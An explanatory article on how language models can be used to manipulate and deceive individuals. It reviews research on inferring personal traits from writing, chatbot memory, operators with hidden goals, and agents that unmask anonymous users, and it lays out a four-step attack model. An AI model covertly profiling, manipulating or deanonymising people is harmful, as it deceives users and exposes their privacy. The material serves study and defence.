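# Language models as tools for manipulating and deceiving individuals: how the misuse works and what guards against it

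## What manipulation is and how a language model can help someone do it

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do many tools that draft emails or answer customers. People can also use language models to cheat or control someone else. A fraudster can have a model write to a lonely stranger every evening for weeks, and a company can offer a friendly chatbot while concealing what it is meant to sell. Both target an individual, unlike propaganda, which is aimed at the public. Most of the concern comes from how easily models can infer facts about a person from ordinary writing, fit a message to that person and keep a conversation going.

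### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Suppose a mechanic wants a customer to pay for new brake pads. He takes off the wheel, measures the old pads in front of her and shows that they are thinner than the manufacturer allows. This is persuasion, which means any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. It is also rational persuasion, because he gives her a reason she can check.

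Now suppose the brake pads have a year left in them. The mechanic says nothing false, but he talks about the customer's children in the back seat, describes a crash he once saw and mentions that he closes in ten minutes. He is manipulating her, because manipulation is persuasion that works by getting around or weakening a person's ability to reason. If he holds up a worn pad from another car and tells her it is hers, he is also deceiving her, because deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) classes deception as a kind of manipulation and manipulation as a kind of persuasion.

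Coercion falls outside the scheme because it takes away a person's options, as when a mechanic keeps a customer's keys until she pays, whereas a person can at least in principle resist persuasion. Nudging changes how a choice is laid out, as when the garage's booking form has "brake check" already ticked. The border between nudging and manipulation is less clear. A surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate exploits a known quirk of judgement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

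Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, often because the target does not notice it. That fits subliminal advertising but not a teenager nagging for a new phone, because both the method and the purpose are obvious. Accounts based on trickery cover Iago's treatment of Othello but have trouble with nagging and emotional blackmail, while accounts based on pressure cover those two but have trouble with Iago. Defining manipulation as influence that weakens reasoning covers both trickery and pressure, though it does not clearly separate manipulation from an ordinary appeal to emotion. This broader definition is useful for fraud because the urgency in a scam message is obvious, yet it still works by leaving the reader no time to think.

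The definition of deception is also disputed. A survey of definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists among the open questions whether a deceiver must aim to create a false belief or may merely keep someone from a true one. One borderline case is a mechanic who knows that another garage fitted new brake pads last month and doesn't tell the customer.

### Process harm and outcome harm

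Manipulation can hurt the customer in two ways. Process harm is damage to her ability to decide for herself, and on the account El-Sayed and colleagues adopt, manipulation always involves some of it. Outcome harm means she ends up worse off, for instance because she has paid for pads she did not need.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. An honest mechanic misled by a faulty gauge causes outcome harm but no process harm. A mechanic who frightens a customer into replacing brake pads that would have failed the following week has manipulated her, even though she benefits from the replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a more serious case, in which a friend manipulates a woman into keeping to her own decision to leave an abusive partner. The friend may have acted rightly on balance, but it seems that finding another way would have been better.

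The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that the problem with manipulation is a loss of autonomy. She argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that much manipulation, in courtship for example, is benign. Her objection matters little for fraud, where the lost savings are enough to condemn the act, but more for a chatbot that steers people towards a product they are then content with, because the main complaint left is that the process itself was harmful.

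The two harms also need different measurements. Evaluators can look for manipulative tactics in a model's text before anyone is harmed, but they can measure outcome harm only by studying what people go on to believe or do. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) and found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict their success, so counting tactics is not a reliable way to estimate outcome harm.

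### What a language model brings to it

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. A good guess about who wrote the text makes the next word easier to predict, even though the task isn't defined in terms of people.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. The articles had no author labels, but a small network trained only to predict the text still learned to encode the type of author. A simple linear classifier correctly identified the type for 98% of new articles from the network's internal state at the fifth token (a token is the unit of text a model reads). When Andreas fixed the starting state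 to the average for the first type of author, the network wrote that author's statements 89% of the time.

An example shows why training favours this. Suppose the two sets do not overlap and are the same size, and an article opens with five statements from the first set. An author who believes only the first set always writes such an opening, while an author who believes both sets does so one time in 32. If both kinds of author are equally common, the odds are 32 to 1 that this one believes only the first set, and a network that tracks those odds will better predict the sixth statement. Real writers are far more complicated than this, and Andreas claimed only that models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs and aims.

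A chat gives a language model a growing sample of one person's writing. A user model is whatever the language model represents about that person, openly or internally. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model inside Llama-2-Chat-13B, an openly available chatbot model from Meta. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a trait from a model's internal activity, on conversations in which separate runs of a language model played the users. The best probes identified age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy.

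Those probe accuracy figures do not establish that the language model holds a user model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier using only short runs of words and letters in the users' messages, with no language model, reached 91% to 98% on the same traits. The role-played users' wording revealed their traits, so a probe could score highly on this data whether or not the language model holds a user model.

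A better test is to change the supposed user model and see how the answers change. Chen and colleagues also tried this. Their chatbot had earlier offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after they set the internal representation to low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compressed what a model had inferred from a conversation into 128 numbers that they could read, edit and write back. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits flipped 78% of the model's answers about the user to a chosen value, compared with 21% for edits to the uncompressed internal state and 13% for random changes of the same size. The method is imprecise, since an edit to one trait also shifted answers about other traits 37% of the time, and the three models tested were small. Still, the evidence that models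 have a usable picture of the user is now much stronger than it was in 2024.

An attacker, meaning a person or group that uses a language model against a target, may not care whether that picture is inside the model or written out, since the attacker can have a model write a profile. The internal picture matters more to someone talking to a chatbot, because it can shape the replies without appearing on the screen.

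Users give language models plenty of personal information that could be used to manipulate them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 825,000 exchanges donated by 300 regular users and found that personal disclosure became more common and more varied over time. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5% of a separate set of 1.24 million ChatGPT messages.

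Memory lets a chatbot carry all of this from one conversation into the next. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources the chatbot may draw on, depending on the user's plan and region. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of them without a detectable request, and 52% held psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure over career decisions. The study detected requests by searching for phrases like "remember" and "note that", so it will have missed some that were worded differently, though hardly enough to change the overall finding.

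The last ingredient is a goal, which can come from the operator, who builds a service on a model. The operator writes the model's standing instructions in a system prompt that the user normally does not see. These instructions can tell a shop's chatbot to be polite or to push one product. A hidden goal is an aim that a chatbot pursues for its operator without telling the user.

### The four steps of an attack

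An attack on one person breaks down into four steps:

1. Learn about the target. The attacker gathers what the person has said openly and infers what they have not, which is called attribute inference.
2. Tailor the approach, so that the subject, tone and apparent sender suit this person.
3. Win trust in conversation.
4. Obtain something: money, secrets such as a password, or an action the target would otherwise refuse.

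A bulk phishing email skips most of the first three. A romance scam may spend months on the third.

Two of the mechanisms of persuasion that El-Sayed and colleagues list, personalisation and building trust, correspond to the middle of this sequence. Personalisation means adapting a model's output to information about one person. It does little harm to anyone's reasoning by itself, and a doctor who knows a patient's history gives better advice. But it also makes manipulation more effective, because a manipulator who knows that someone is prone to anxiety can frighten them more easily. Trust can also help or harm, and flattery, mirrored emotions and claims of shared interests can all build it. This makes safeguards harder to design, because each of the first three steps can look like good service and the attack may become recognisable only at the fourth.

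The third step is stronger in dialogue than in a letter or an advertisement. A model can adjust its tactics to each reply, and over a long exchange it can influence a person too gradually for them to notice. El-Sayed and colleagues add the concern that nobody reviews most of these conversations.

### Outside attackers and operators with a hidden goal

The four steps differ depending on who controls the model. An outside attacker is the model's user, and he reaches his target through a platform such as a dating site or messaging app. The target may not know that a model is involved. The attacker must find his own information, get past any refusals the developer (the company that trained the model) built in, and persuade a stranger to answer.

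An operator who runs a chat service with a hidden goal already has most of what manipulation requires. The target is the user, who opened the chat herself and supplies information about herself as she talks. She often knows she is talking to a machine, and only the operator's aim is concealed from her. The operator also keeps a record of past conversations, so it can keep learning about her for as long as she uses the service. Platforms are well placed to notice a fraudster who contacts hundreds of strangers, but they can't see conversations inside someone else's app.

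*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises a third case, in which a system learns to manipulate people although nobody intended it to.

### Why a long deception needs a model of the listener

A long deception is harder to sustain than a single lie. In a romance fraud that lasts two months, hundreds of messages must each be plausible to one person who remembers the earlier ones, and a single claim she finds unbelievable can end her trust for good. Anyone who keeps up such a deception therefore seems to need a good understanding of what the victim believes, what she would check, and how readily she trusts.

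Small differences in the risk of exposure compound over many claims. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of ending the deception, the deception lasts through 100 claims about 13% of the time. If the risk is 0.5%, it lasts about 61% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why knowing a little more about the target could matter a great deal over months and hardly at all in one email.

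The argument rests on four premises:

- One unbelievable claim can end the trust.
- What a target finds believable depends on facts about her in particular, beyond what holds for most people.
- A deceiver who knows more of those facts makes fewer unbelievable claims.
- No cheaper method does the same job.

The fourth premise looks the weakest. A fraudster who sends one crude story to thousands of people loses everyone who finds it unbelievable and keeps the few who don't, so he can find susceptible people without knowing anything about them in advance. This method is far less useful to an attacker who wants one particular person. Live feedback also reduces the need for prior knowledge, because a deceiver who sees doubt in a reply can retreat and repair the story. But the deceiver is then building a model of the listener during the conversation, so this weakens the case for research beforehand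 more than the case for having a model at all.

Experiments could test the second and third premises without harming anyone. Researchers could give a model varying amounts of a volunteer's writing, have it predict which statements the volunteer would doubt, and compare its predictions with ones based on population averages. Predicting age or gender accurately would not be an adequate test, because a deceiver needs to know what a person believes and how readily they believe what they are told, and predictions about these are much harder to score.

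The first premise can be partly tested. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to a chatbot with no memory, one that remembered earlier sessions, or one given their survey answers beforehand. The experiment tests whether memory makes people feel closer to the chatbot, share more intimate details or accept incorrect information. If remembered details did make people accept errors, that would complicate the argument, because knowing the target would help a manipulator get away with a bad claim as well as avoid making one. Evidence on the fourth premise would have to come mostly from records of real frauds, because no ethics board would approve a months-long deception with someone's savings at stake. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes in their own experiments low for that reason.

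## Inferring personal traits from a person's writing

People rarely mention their age, income or home town in a post about something else, but they often leave clues to all three. Guessing traits from such clues is called attribute inference. Researchers used to need a separate classifier for each trait, trained on texts by many writers whose age or gender they already knew. A language model can answer questions about a text's author without this step, using associations it learned in its original training.

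### From clues to ranked guesses

Suppose a member of an international gardening forum posts: "Tomatoes drowned again. On nights for the third bank holiday running, so I only get out there after the school run." A model can combine the post's wording with general knowledge to guess the writer's country, job and age, none of which the post mentions.

| Clue | General knowledge | Guesses, likeliest first |
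| --- | --- | --- |
| "bank holiday" | The usual term in Britain and Ireland | United Kingdom, Ireland |
| "on nights" | Hospitals, care homes and warehouses run night shifts, even on holidays | Nurse, care worker, warehouse worker |
| "school run" | Parents take young children to school | Thirties, forties, twenties |

Several weak clues can combine into strong evidence about a writer. Suppose one forum member in ten is British, so the odds that a given member is British are 1 to 9. If "bank holiday" is 20 times as common in British posts as in others, a post containing it raises the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. If the post also contains "school run", and that phrase is five times as common in British posts, the odds rise to 100 to 9, or 92%. The numbers are illustrative, and a model doesn't write out this calculation, but this is roughly why an ordinary post can reveal so much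 about its writer.

The same arithmetic can make a guess too confident, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent. These clues are not, since a foreigner who mentions a bank holiday is quite likely to be Irish, and Irish parents do the school run too. A model might also guess that the writer is a woman, which would be wrong if the writer were a father who works nights.

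### The Reddit study

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first comprehensive test of how well pretrained language models infer personal traits from text. They labelled 520 Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments, by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the nine models received only the comments.

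GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched the human label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex, at 97.8%, and worst on income, at 62.5%. The 86.2% for location is arguably more impressive than the figure for sex, because the model had to name a place instead of choosing between two options.

Some clues require specialised knowledge. In one of the study's examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that he lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Other clues require reasoning. For example, a writer who remembers watching the 1969 moon landing in first grade must have been born around 1963. GPT-4 did better on cases where a human had to look something up than on somewhat easier ones that took more reasoning.

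Larger models scored higher. Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 66% with 70 billion.

The cost may matter more than the accuracy. Labelling the profiles took two people a total of 112 hours, which at $20 an hour comes to about $2,250. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. That is roughly 4 cents a profile instead of more than $4, so an attacker can investigate people without first having a reason to single them out.

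These accuracy figures don't apply to Reddit users in general. Staab and colleagues drew the comments from 381 forums that they expected to reveal personal attributes, such as forums for particular cities. They also scored models only on answers that a labeller had been at least "quite certain" of, which left 1,066 of a possible 4,160 (eight attributes for each of 520 people). The figures therefore cover only the quarter or so of cases in which a human could find an answer, and an attacker would not know in advance which cases those were.

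The labels were also human judgements that the users had not confirmed. When two labellers worked on the same profiles, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes. On those, the accuracy of GPT-4's first guess rose to 92.7%, so some of its apparent errors may have been labelling mistakes. In a separate test with known answers, GPT-4 correctly identified the gender of 90.2% of 1,900 Twitter users from 100 tweets each. The best specialised system in a 2018 competition scored 82.2% on a similar set.

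### Dating profiles and the Brier score

Dating profiles can also be used to check a model's guesses against what people say about themselves. OKCupid profiles from 2012 contain short essays along with the user's stated gender, age, ethnicity, education and sexual orientation. In one experiment, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, read about 300 words of essay text from each of several hundred profiles and assigned a probability to each possible value of these traits.

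| Trait | Accuracy of always guessing the majority | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (30 and under, or over 30) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

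The Brier score measures how well a model's confidence matches the results. Each person's score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gave each answer and that answer's actual value, which is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. The average over everyone ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and always wrong).

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a writer is a woman and a 20% chance that the writer is a man. If the writer is a woman, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08, where lower is better. If the writer is a man, it is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. A model that always gives 50–50 scores 0.5 either way, which is the baseline for gender in the table. Being wrong at 80% confidence therefore worsens the score by 0.78 relative to the baseline, while being right improves it by only 0.42.

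The results for age show why accuracy alone can mislead. GPT-3.5 guessed the right age group more often than the baseline did, but its Brier score was slightly worse because it gave high probabilities to wrong answers. Recalibration, which adjusts the stated probabilities to match how often the guesses are right, improved the Brier score for age from 0.53 to 0.31 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

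The 67% accuracy for sexuality is lower than the accuracy of labelling everyone straight. In a group of 1,000 writers, of whom 930 are straight and 70 are not, labelling everyone straight produces 70 errors, while the model makes 330. At most 70 of the model's errors can concern people who are not straight, so it must mislabel at least 260 straight people. Even if it correctly identified all 70 people who are not straight, they would make up fewer than one in five of the people it flagged.

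Someone searching for that minority might still prefer the model, because calling everyone straight finds none of them. But the table probably makes GPT-3.5 look better on sexuality than it was. Always predicting a 93% to 7% split scores about 0.13 on a sample with that split, not 0.29, so the two baseline columns seem to come from different samples. Even the recalibrated score of 0.18 is worse than 0.13.

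The result for gender held up better. Removing profiles whose essays contained words that gave away the writer's gender lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%. Accuracy was 80% on newer student essays about set topics. These essays could not have been in the training data. A brief trial of a GPT-4 model showed no clear improvement, so 300 words may not reveal enough for higher accuracy.

### Personality and what a correlation is worth

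Knowing a person's age and home town helps an attacker sound plausible, but their temperament is a better guide to what might frighten or flatter them. Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress). They measure these traits with questionnaires that people fill in about themselves.

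In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the personality traits of 1,000 Facebook users from their 200 most recent posts. The average correlation with the users' questionnaire scores was 0.29 (0.31 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for GPT-3.5), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Models trained specifically for the task had reached 0.37 in earlier work. Much of the accuracy came from the first 20 posts.

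A correlation of 0.29 is of little use for judging one person. The ratings account for only about 8% of the variation between people (0.29 squared). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that someone rated above average really is above average is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. For 0.29, that chance is 59%, against 50% for a coin toss. If an attacker planned approaches around targets' supposed anxiety, about four in ten of those targets would actually be less anxious than average.

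A correlation that size is more useful for choosing among many people. Suppose an attacker ranks 10,000 people by inferred neuroticism and keeps the top 1,000. On the same assumptions, about 210 of those chosen are actually among the 1,000 most neurotic, compared with 100 in a random selection, but the other 790 or so are chosen wrongly.

A low correlation doesn't mean a human would have done better. Facebook friends of 68 of the users had also rated them on a short questionnaire, and these ratings correlated 0.30 with the users' own, even though friends know a person from far more than her posts. A sample of 68 is too small to settle the comparison.

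### Later tests of personality inference

Newer general-purpose models have not clearly done better on social media posts. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) reports how OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the personalities of 1,214 Italian Facebook users. Even when averaged across both models and two years of posts, the ratings correlated with self-reports at only 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. The self-report questionnaire had just two items per trait, which probably lowered the correlations.

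The two models' estimates matched each other much more closely, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.83. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because two models can make the same errors about how extraverts write.

Even with interviews, which ought to be more revealing, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) reports a highest correlation of 0.27 for three models given transcripts from 555 people, who had talked about recent emotional and social experiences. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reused 518 of those interviews and found that simply asking GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, again gave weak and inconsistent results.

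Further training made the predictions more accurate. Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews and their questionnaire scores, then tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.72 means the model correctly places a person above or below average 76% of the time.

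That result needs repeating on other data before anyone relies on it. The test set held only about 100 people, and the results for extraversion were unstable between the two runs. The interviewees also came from five groups, including firefighters, multiple sclerosis patients and first-year students, and each group was asked partly different questions, so a model could have gained some of its accuracy by recognising the group. To train a model this way, an attacker would also need texts and questionnaire answers from several hundred people, though a company that runs personality quizzes might have them.

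The most favourable result for general-purpose models comes from more personal material. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores matched self-reports at least as closely as the usual benchmarks, including how well people who know each other agree. They also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which is stronger evidence than a match with a questionnaire. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* cautions that the study did not directly compare the models with friends or family.

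Ordinary requests for help reveal much less about a person's personality than a conversation designed to assess it. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), 566 people each exchanged 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot. The mean correlation between inferred and self-reported traits was 0.12 when the chatbot acted as a plain assistant, 0.22 when it tried to get acquainted and 0.44 when its hidden task was to assess personality. People found the covert assessment as pleasant as the friendly chat.

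### What chat logs reveal

Real chat histories are longer than these experimental conversations. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 people and trained a small language model to place each user in one of three levels on each personality trait. The model beat random guessing in several cases. In chats about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy for extraversion was 44% above the baseline, which would mean it was right 48% of the time if the baseline were one in three.

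*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a best accuracy of 61% for predicting personality traits. Longer chat histories improved accuracy, and conscientiousness was the hardest trait to predict. The researchers considered the risk to any one person small but the risk at large scale major, which is consistent with a correlation of 0.29.

Demographic facts are easier to infer from a person's writing than personality. Zaman and Garimella had ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age, gender and country. They removed messages that openly stated demographic details, gave the rest to Llama-3.3-70B, and scored its guesses with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of guesses that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that the model finds).

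The language model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48 for a conventional classifier. It did much better on country but only slightly better on age. When it got gender or country right, it usually did so within the first 5% of a person's messages.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. Precision for women was 76% but recall was only 50%, because the model tended to assume that technical questions came from men. It placed many Pakistani users in the United States or Britain, partly because their English was fluent. It correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over, so a fraudster using it to look for older people would not have found any. Overall accuracy can hide these errors, which mean that the risk of exposure falls mostly on people who match the stereotypes.

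The researchers also tried to infer the beliefs and social position of 212 of the Indian users. Predictions from chat logs had F1 scores of 0.78 for education, 0.71 for religion, 0.56 for income and 0.52 for voting preference. YouTube searches predicted religion better, with an F1 of 0.83, but chat logs were the best of four sources for voting preference. These estimates are rough because they come from only 212 people.

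### Emotional state and vulnerability

People type in much of the information that would make them vulnerable, so a model doesn't need to infer it. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) used an open model to sort 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from the same four countries and found personal health information in 21% of them. Some of the riskiest involved stigmatised conditions or precise locations.

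ChatGPT's memory, which saves most entries without being asked, could make such disclosures last longer. Zaman and Hoque found that it tended to record passing symptoms as permanent diagnostic traits. A user who asks about one bad week of sleep could end up with insomnia listed in their profile. An inaccurate label might still help a manipulator who only wants a plausible opening, but it is not evidence that a model can detect emotional distress.

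An AI assistant can also reveal a user's traits in what it writes for them. *InferPriv* (2026) is a benchmark in which an assistant uses saved memories to draft a reply for a user. A second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then sees only that reply and gives up to three ranked guesses about the user. Limiting the second model to the reply brings the test closer to ordinary life, where a stranger may see only one email. A guess that restates the visible request, such as "wants a low-salt meal", does not count, but a guess about the medical condition behind it could.

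### Reading a person and simulating one

Studies in which a model simulates a personality do not show whether it can infer one from a person's writing. An inference study gives the model a real person's writing and compares its guess with something known about that person. A simulation study gives the model a description, called a persona, and has it answer as such a person might. A model could do this convincingly for an anxious 40-year-old without being able to recognise one from their writing.

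A model can also get group patterns right while misjudging individuals. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites work in which models reproduced how scores on different psychological scales vary together, with an R² above 0.89 (1 would be a perfect fit). A model could do that if it had learned that anxious people tend to be less outgoing, even if it couldn't tell whether a particular person is anxious.

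Adding detail to a persona doesn't reliably make the simulation better. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that richer descriptions made simulated people more alike inside the model. Personas with only an age and a gender predicted user behaviour with 61.8% accuracy, against 50.7% for detailed, expert-written customer profiles. Inferring traits from a person's writing, however, has tended to improve with more text, at least up to a point, so results from one kind of study should not be applied to the other.

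*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) builds personality profiles from public chat logs and uses them to study simulated users. It warns that the profiles can be inaccurate and are not reliable assessments of any individual.

### Which useful traits have researchers measured?

The traits that matter most to a manipulator are mostly not the ones that researchers have tested.

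| Trait | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Gender, country, education | Often accurate against self-reports, with errors that follow stereotypes |
| Age | Weaker, and very poor for older users in one large sample |
| Big Five traits | Usually weak from posts, stronger from personal narratives or after further training |
| Religion, voting preference | Tested on a small sample, with voting much harder |
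| Life satisfaction, self-disclosure, belief in astrology | Tested on Facebook posts with older language models |
| Health problems | Often stated outright, so seldom a test of inference |
| Loneliness, credulity, readiness to trust | Not measured in any of these studies |

The older results in the table come from *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses* (Cutler and Kulis, 2018), which predicted 20 traits from people's posts. Low life satisfaction is related to loneliness, and belief in astrology might be related to credulity, but neither is an adequate substitute, because someone can be satisfied with her life but lonely this month, or believe in astrology but refuse to give a caller her bank details.

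Loneliness would be fairly easy to test, because psychologists have standard questionnaires for it and researchers could pair the answers with donated chats. Gullibility is harder to test, because people may not know how gullible they are, and someone who sees through an investment scam may still believe a caller who claims to be her grandson.

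## Identifying anonymous people and drawing out more information

An attacker who has worked out that a gardening forum member is probably a British nurse in her thirties still can't contact her outside the forum. He needs her name, or another account where she has said more about herself. Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a real person or to another account. He could also offer her a chatbot that gets her to reveal personal details he would otherwise have to infer.

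### From a profile to a name

Several facts that each fit thousands of people may together fit only one. Suppose the nurse lives in a town of 100,000, where one person in 50 is a nurse, one in five has a child at primary school and one in ten keeps an allotment. If those facts are independent, about 40 people fit all three. If she has also mentioned coming second in last year's marrow competition, the local paper may have printed her name. These numbers are invented, but Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out about 87% of Americans.

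Software could do this kind of matching long before language models, if the data came in tables. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Forum posts are free text, so someone had to read them, form a theory about the writer and check it by hand. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that people stayed anonymous because identifying them took so much work, not because it was impossible.

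### The Hacker News test

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent (a language model that can search the web and act on what it finds) could identify people from summaries of their online posts. The agent was given summaries for 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site. It named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. It nearly always declined to name the rest. Each profile cost between $1 and $4. The researchers withheld their code and prompts, but developers would find this misuse hard to detect because the individual steps, such as summarising posts and searching the web, look like ordinary use.

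The people in this test were unusually easy to find. All 338 had linked to their LinkedIn page from their Hacker News profile, which is how the researchers knew who they were. A language model then removed names, links and other direct identifiers, but people who link to their CV have probably not been careful about what else they post. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify, and their smaller tests on Reddit support this. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics and gave five wrong names. It identified only 9 of 36 people from a software careers forum, where many comments were too generic to identify anyone.

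To compare language models with older methods, the researchers reversed the task, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the threshold set so that 99% of matches were correct, the language models found 45.1% of the accounts, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

That gap exists partly because the older method handles prose badly. It does well on the Netflix data it was designed for. When Ko and colleagues gave it eight slightly altered ratings from one person, it picked that person out of 1,000 about 98% of the time, compared with 99% for OpenAI's GPT-5. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, the older method 56% to 60%, and another language model, Claude 4.5, 53%. The main advantage of language models is that they can start from ordinary writing.

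The number of candidates matters less than how much a person has written. With 90% of its matches right, the method found 68% of LinkedIn users among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% among a million, though nobody has tested that. In a test that matched Reddit users across film forums, the method found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

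### When most profiles have no match

Everyone in the Hacker News test had a public identity to find, but many real accounts belong to people who have shared too little about themselves elsewhere to be matched. For example, an attacker might run the agent on 1,000 profiles, of which only 100 have a findable match.

| | Profiles | Right names | Wrong names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match exists | 100 | 67 | 7 |
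| No match exists | 900 | 0 | 67 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 | 74 |

The attacker ends up with 141 names, of which 67 are right, so precision falls from 90% to 48%. This assumes that when there is no right person to find, the agent still names a wrong person 7.4% of the time (25 of 338), the same rate as when there is one. The Hacker News test did not measure this. The true rate could be lower, because an agent that finds no convincing match may give no name, or higher, because there is no right person for the agent to choose over a similar one.

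A more cautious attacker can act only on the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues tested this by matching Reddit users' earlier comments to their later ones, after adding 5,000 people who had no match. They report that an attacker using a strict threshold could still find at least 9% of the people who have a match, at 90% precision, even if only one profile in 10,000 has one.

The test included only 5,000 unmatched people, too few to support the one-in-10,000 figure. In a million such profiles, 100 would have a match and the attack would find nine of them. For 90% of its identifications to be correct, it could wrongly name only one of the other 999,900 people. Even if the test showed no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 in 5,000. The result is much more reliable for the example above. Even at that error rate, a strict attacker with 1,000 profiles would name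 about nine people correctly and one or two wrongly. He would miss most of the 67 people the looser method finds, but nearly all of his identifications would be correct.

### Interview transcripts and writing style

Most of the evidence from people who really were anonymous comes from a single set of interviews. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, interviewed 1,250 professionals about their use of AI and published the transcripts with identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the transcripts of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It gave 11 names, and the researchers judged nine of them correct, although they had no list of participants to check against.

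*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. It accepted a name only if it came up in at least three of four separate runs, and 43 people (3.4%) met that standard. A direct search had produced a person's name for 72 interviews, of which 42 held up when the search was repeated. This is a warning against trusting a single run, and even a name that keeps coming up could be wrong.

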